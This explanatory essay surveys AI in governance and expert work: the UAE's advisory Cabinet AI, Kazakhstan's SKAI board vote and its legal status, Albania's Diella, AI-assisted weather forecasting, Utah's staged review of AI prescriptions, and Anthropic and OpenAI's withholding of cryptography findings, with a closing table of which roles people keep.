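In June 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that its National Artificial Intelligence System would become an "advisory member" of the Cabinet from January 2026. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle* lists the system's tasks as supporting decisions, analysing them in real time, giving technical advice and making policies more efficient. The system also advises the boards of all federal bodies and government companies, and the ministerial council that reviews proposals for the Cabinet, but ministers and directors keep the right to decide.

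A drawback of having one system advise every board is that its opinion can be counted several times. Suppose a federal health agency's board adopts a plan partly because the system supports it, and the ministerial council and the Cabinet then approve the plan with advice from the same system. If all three relied on the system, their approvals are not three independent judgments.

Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council* reports that the government renamed the ministerial council after AI and development in April 2026. A human deputy prime minister chairs the council, which still only makes recommendations to the Cabinet. The government also wants half of its sectors, services and operations to adopt AI agents within two years, for "more autonomous execution and decision-making." If that happens, machines will gain more control over permits and payments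 than over anything the Cabinet discusses.

These announcements state what the systems are for, but none gives an example of advice that changed a decision. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* describes the system's role in one sentence. Showing that advice had changed a decision would require a record of what ministers intended before they saw it and what they decided afterwards, which cabinets rarely publish.

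### A vote on the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund

Kazakhstan went further on paper by giving an AI system a vote on the board of its sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna. The fund controls the main national companies and has $96 billion in assets. The government, its only shareholder, elected the system, called SKAI, to the board on 26 September 2025. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) introduced SKAI as a "digital independent member" with voting rights. *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (Marabai, 2025) reports that SKAI can vote on strategic, financial and governance decisions.

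The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* describes SKAI's first meeting, which Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) dates to 17 October. SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75% in a year, from 411 billion to 721 billion tenge, and that the fund would comfortably exceed its plan for the year. Calculating the increase takes only a spreadsheet. The published figures also show 7,227 contracts with 497 producers, compared with 414 contracts with 516 producers a year earlier. The 414 looks like a misprint, since it would mean fewer contracts than producers. A director ought to query a figure like this, whether the error was SKAI's or a press officer's.

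Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* records that SKAI took part in six of seven board meetings in 2025. In January 2026 the fund's head of digitalisation explained in BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026) that each meeting has three to seven items, and that SKAI produces an opinion on each one and votes on that basis. By then it had voted "for" on practically all of them, like the other members.

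One vote rarely matters on such a board. From late September until 20 December there were six human directors, so if everyone voted, SKAI could have broken a three–three tie. With seven human directors, its vote matters only if they split four to three, and then it can only create a tie. If the humans nearly always agree, SKAI's vote changes nothing, though its opinion might still influence theirs.

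The near-unanimous record doesn't show whether SKAI's analysis is any good. Management prepares proposals before they reach the board, so most may deserve approval. A better test would be to give SKAI a mix of old proposals, some successful and some that the fund later regretted. However, the fund built SKAI on board decisions going back to 2008, so SKAI might repeat what the board decided at the time.

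SKAI's independence is doubtful too. The government elected it, a ministry owns the language model behind it, and it runs on a supercomputer owned by one of the fund's companies. Fergana News quotes the media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko, who points out that people will write SKAI's prompts and that outsiders will never know how those prompts were framed. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists four of the board's eight members as independent directors, and SKAI isn't one of the four.

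### Who is liable for SKAI's vote

Kazakh company law allows only a natural person, meaning a human being, to be a director. The fund Samruk-Kazyna, which added an AI to its board, replied to critics that a special law lets its shareholder elect the board. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, answers that this law determines who elects the directors but doesn't change who can be one. The financial regulator took a similar view in a letter that a minority shareholders' association published. According to the Russian news agency TASS (January 2026), the regulator wrote that the rule binds every joint-stock company, including state-owned ones, and that an independent director must have professional judgement and personal responsibility.

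SKAI can't be sued or pay damages. The people who upload its documents and set it up for meetings could be sued, but they aren't directors. The problem is most serious when the board votes without meeting, as it did on 16 of 21 occasions in 2025. Directors then return ballots, and somebody has to submit SKAI's. Ospanov warns that a court might treat someone submitting its ballot as delegation, which the law forbids. It is also unclear whether SKAI counts towards the quorum.

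A director who voted against a decision, or missed the vote, can challenge it in court if the board broke the rules. A shareholder can too, but the only shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI. Ospanov advises investors who do business with the fund to get a written promise of compensation in case a court cancels a decision because of SKAI's part in it.

SKAI stayed on the board after the regulator's letter. KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), a stock exchange notice from May, counts SKAI among the board's eight people. But Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* describes it as a platform that the board uses for analysis, which is probably closer to what it does. The same document sets a target for the fund's companies to make up to 70% of decisions with AI support within two years, which could matter much more than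 SKAI's vote.

*Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026) reports that Kazakhstan's president criticised the "ineffective boards of directors" of the Samruk Kazyna fund on 1 December 2026, the day it got a new chief executive. The government has a month to propose reforms. The president also complained that the fund writes its own procurement rules, does the buying and checks its own compliance. An AI system on the board doesn't fix that conflict of interest, because the fund also controls the system.

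### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister that would take over decisions on public tenders and make them free of corruption. Diella had begun early that year as an assistant on the government's online services portal, where it helped people obtain official documents.

The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, Diella, so a person legally answers for it. Reuters reported at the time that the government had given no details of human oversight, or of how it would stop someone manipulating the system. Tender decisions were supposed to move to Diella in steps. Its work on the portal is much better documented than any decision about a tender.

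Even a system that scored every bid consistently would still allow corruption, because an official who wants a friend's firm to win can write the requirements so that only that firm meets them. In December 2025, Albanian prosecutors put the director of the agency that developed Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The case shows why someone outside the agency has to check the system, though it doesn't show that anyone tampered with Diella. Losing bidders also need a person to complain to, and Albania already has a public procurement commission for that.

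### AI among the people who prepare the papers

Most AI advice reaches ministers and boards less visibly, through the staff who write their briefing papers. In mid-2025 the OECD and the World Economic Forum surveyed 167 people in 55 countries who work in strategic foresight, which means helping organisations plan for possible futures. The World Economic Forum's *What AI’s role in strategic foresight tells us about the future* reports that two-thirds of them already used AI in some part of this work.

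They mostly used AI for early research, such as summarising material, scanning for new developments and grouping related signs of change. Fewer used it to challenge their own ideas, and very few had built it into the whole process. Almost all thought that AI supplements human insight without replacing it. One would expect people to say this about their own profession, though the way they used AI at the time was consistent with it.

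When asked about the main benefit, 39% named saving time and only 7% named better quality or scope. Many found AI's output shallow, weren't sure what they could rely on, and worried about its dependence on English-language and Western sources, so some of the time saved on research goes into checking. Some also feared losing their own skills.

The survey is small and predates the AI forecasters that matched superforecasters in 2026, but it points to the easily missed role of scanning the news. Whoever does this decides which developments a minister hears about. If an AI summary leaves out a strike at a foreign port because only local papers covered it, the minister won't know to ask about it, even though she makes every decision herself.

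### How weather forecasters' work changed

Weather services have used machine guidance for more than half a century, long enough to show how it affects the people who work with it. *The Use of Model Output Statistics (MOS) in Objective Weather Forecasting* (Glahn and Lowry, 1972) described a method that the US National Weather Service adopted. A physics model simulates the atmosphere on a coarse grid, which can miss a valley or a shoreline. Statisticians compare the model's past output with local instrument readings and fit an equation that corrects the difference. If the model's forecasts for a valley airport are 2 degrees too warm on clear nights, the equation subtracts 2 degrees.

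Forecasters could change these numbers. Baars and Mass (2005), in *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Compared to Operational, Consensus, and Weighted Model Output Statistics*, found that a simple average of several of these products did as well as the forecasters overall, or better. The forecasters did relatively well on the first day ahead and when temperatures were far from normal.

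*Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak and colleagues, 2014) reports that forecasters at a national centre beat the two main American models by 20–40% at predicting an inch of rain over the next day. When the forecasters changed the guidance for maximum temperature by 8°F or more, the forecast usually improved a lot, which fits Grove and Meehl's advice to overrule a formula only in clear-cut cases. But the forecasters didn't beat the best corrected combination of models available at about the same time.

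If forecasters add little to the accuracy of tomorrow's temperature forecast, their time is better spent helping people respond to warnings. In 2011, a tornado killed about 160 people in Joplin, Missouri, even though the Weather Service had issued a warning 17 minutes before it touched down. The agency's review found that most residents didn't take shelter at once. Many waited for confirmation, some because they had heard so many sirens before, and a more accurate forecast wouldn't have solved that problem.

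*Evolving the National Weather Service to Build a Weather-Ready Nation* (Uccellini and Ten Hoeve, 2019) describes how the agency made advising emergency managers central to its work. Forecasters now start from an automatic blend of many models and spend more of their time telling mayors, school districts and stadiums what weather is likely, sometimes from inside the local emergency centre. Forecasters still decide whether to issue a warning, and local officials decide whether to evacuate.

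Setting thresholds also requires local knowledge. Three inches of snow can paralyse Atlanta but is routine in Buffalo, so the Weather Service uses different criteria for winter warnings in different places. A model can predict the snowfall, but someone who knows how many snowploughs Atlanta has must work out how it will affect the city.

Advice helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. In July 2025, a flash flood killed more than 100 people in Kerr County, Texas. The Weather Service had issued a flash flood warning at 1:14 a.m., but the county's emergency management coordinator later told legislators that he had been ill and asleep. The local forecast office had extra staff on duty that night, but its post for coordinating warnings with local officials had been vacant since spring. Nobody can say whether filling it would have saved lives.

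### What AI weather models have changed

The new AI weather models learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, instead of solving equations of motion. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put one into regular use in February 2025, alongside its physics model, and reported that it was up to 20% better on some measures. The American weather agency, NOAA, followed in December. It said its main AI model needs 0.3% of the computing power of the physics model and finishes in about 40 minutes. Forecasters can run such a model many more times, which gives them better information about how uncertain a forecast is.

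Hurricane Melissa showed how forecasters use these models. In October 2025, a forecaster at the US National Hurricane Center wrote that about 40 of 50 runs of a Google DeepMind model had Melissa reaching Category 5, the top of the scale. He predicted rapid strengthening but wasn't ready to forecast Category 5 because the storm's path was uncertain. A few days later, Melissa hit Jamaica as a Category 5 hurricane.

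The model's majority forecast was right, and the forecaster was too cautious. But he published the model's results and his reasons for caution, so an emergency manager in Jamaica could prepare for the worse case, which a single official number would have hidden.

Forecasters sometimes have good reason to doubt the AI. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found that a leading physics model did better than several AI models on record heat, cold and wind. The AI models tended to underestimate how far the weather would exceed the old record. Warnings matter most on such days, so someone has to notice when the weather is leaving the range the AI learned from. The European AI model also takes its starting conditions from the older physics-based system, so an agency that scrapped that system to save money would lose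 the AI model's starting conditions too.

### Review that shrinks as a pilot grows

A weather service can compare every forecast with the weather. A medical regulator has to decide how much to check before it knows how well a system works. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, a Becker's Hospital Review article from October 2026, describes how the state did this for an AI from the company Nolla Health. The AI can prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of creams and other treatments for the skin. Review becomes lighter in three stages:

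| Patients | What the physician does | Can the physician stop a mistake before the patient gets the prescription? |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | Yes |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards | No, but can correct it |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | No, and will never see most of them |

The person therefore takes part in every decision at first and later only checks samples. Acne is a sensible place to try this because it is common, the treatment options are limited, and most mistakes do little lasting harm. There are exceptions, since doctors advise against some acne creams in pregnancy.

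Suppose the AI makes a serious mistake with one patient in 200. The chance that the first 100 patients include no such mistake is 61%, so a first stage with none would be only mildly reassuring. The chance of none in 500 patients is about 8%. If the physician notices only half of the serious mistakes, the chance of seeing none in 500 rises to about 29%.

A weekly sample catches common faults but usually misses rare ones. If the AI writes 400 prescriptions a week, two of them seriously wrong, and the physician checks 20 at random, the sample will include a bad one about one week in ten. It would help to choose some cases deliberately, such as those of patients who take other medicines or who come back with a complaint.

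Utah already allowed another company, Doctronic, to use AI to renew nearly 200 common medications. Physicians there review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, Politico reported in January 2026. Counting by class is a useful refinement, because a system could otherwise pass its trial on blood-pressure pills and then renew an unusual drug that nobody had checked. Doctronic also took out malpractice insurance that covers its AI, which gives an injured patient a source of compensation but doesn't establish who should have noticed the mistake.

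In both pilots the state decides what the machine may prescribe and when review can ease. People acting for the state chose the numbers 100 and 500, which work like an action threshold. A higher number takes more of physicians' time, and a lower one lets more faults reach patients before anyone notices them. It would also make sense to tighten review again after the company updates its model, because the count of past patients is weaker evidence about a new version.

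### Deciding who may know

Sometimes the hardest decision about a finding is whom to tell. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first. They haven't named the algorithms and are withholding their methods.

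Machines did much of the work of finding these weaknesses, but people at two private companies decided who would hear about them. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both plan to finish moving to those standards in the first half of 2027.

Anthropic had made the opposite choice five months earlier. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), it published an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a new digital signature standard. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. No one was using HAWK yet, so publication protected future users without exposing any existing system. Publishing an attack on an algorithm already in use would also help attackers target systems that hadn't switched yet, and replacing cryptography in banks, phones and power stations can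 take years.

Withholding details can also do harm. A hospital that doesn't know which algorithm is weak can't tell which of its systems to fix first. Outside mathematicians can't check the result or look for an easy repair. Rumours also spread when details are missing. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, although the Financial Times reported that the findings don't break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance.

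The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that the United States briefed Britain's cyber agency, which judged the discovery new and valid and saw no immediate threat. That check is better than relying on the companies alone, but Britain depended on Washington to learn of the discovery, and a bank in Nairobi knows only what the public knows.

A government that is told first might also keep the weakness secret for its own use, because intelligence agencies break into other countries' networks as well as protecting their own. In the United States, officials use a formal process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for spying. In this case, the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks on 2 December to switch faster, which suggests that defence came first, at least at home.

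Code-breaking discoveries have been withheld before. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) revealed that IBM's designers had known about a powerful method of code-breaking since 1974 and kept it secret after discussions with the National Security Agency. Academics independently found the method and published it only around 1990. Secrecy is unlikely to last 16 years this time, because two companies reached their results separately and others are building similar models. Those who withhold results are therefore mostly deciding how to use a limited head start, so it is important that somebody tells hospitals and banks what to replace before it runs out.

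### Which roles people have handed over

The cases involve seven roles, and institutions have treated them very differently:

| Role | What machines do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Setting aims | Advise | Ministers, boards and legislatures choose the aims |
| Choosing thresholds | Apply them | Weather services set warning criteria, and Utah set the stages of its pilot |
| Checking findings | Correct and combine other models' output | Forecasters and physicians look for errors, though Utah's physicians check fewer cases over time |
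| Deciding on release | Nothing documented | Forecasters issue warnings, and company leaders decide who learns of a weakness |
| Deciding what to do | Prescribe acne treatments, and cast one vote in eight in Kazakhstan | Local officials order evacuations, and ministers make policy |
| Answering for the result | Nothing | Rama answers for Diella, and human directors for their own votes |
| Hearing appeals | Nothing documented | Doctors, courts and procurement bodies reconsider decisions |

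A machine's title is a poor guide to how much it controls. SKAI has formal authority that its country's regulator considers unlawful, and its vote has probably never changed a result. Nolla's AI has no title, but after its first 100 patients it decides what each patient puts on their face that evening. The automatic blend of weather models has no title either, but forecasts that millions of people use start from it.

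Institutions hand decisions to machines most readily when there are many similar cases, mistakes do little harm and somebody can see the results. They have kept rarer roles, such as setting an aim or deciding whether to publish a dangerous finding. Checking falls between these two groups. It takes time on every case, so it is the role a busy agency will be most tempted to cut, and to outsiders, checking a sample of 20 cases a week looks much like supervision.

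Nobody has found a way to transfer accountability to a machine, which can't pay compensation, lose an election or apologise in a way that a family would accept. Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, is accountable for Diella, the country's AI minister, and can change it or switch it off. A physician who reviews a sample of prescriptions written by someone else's AI may not be able to do either.
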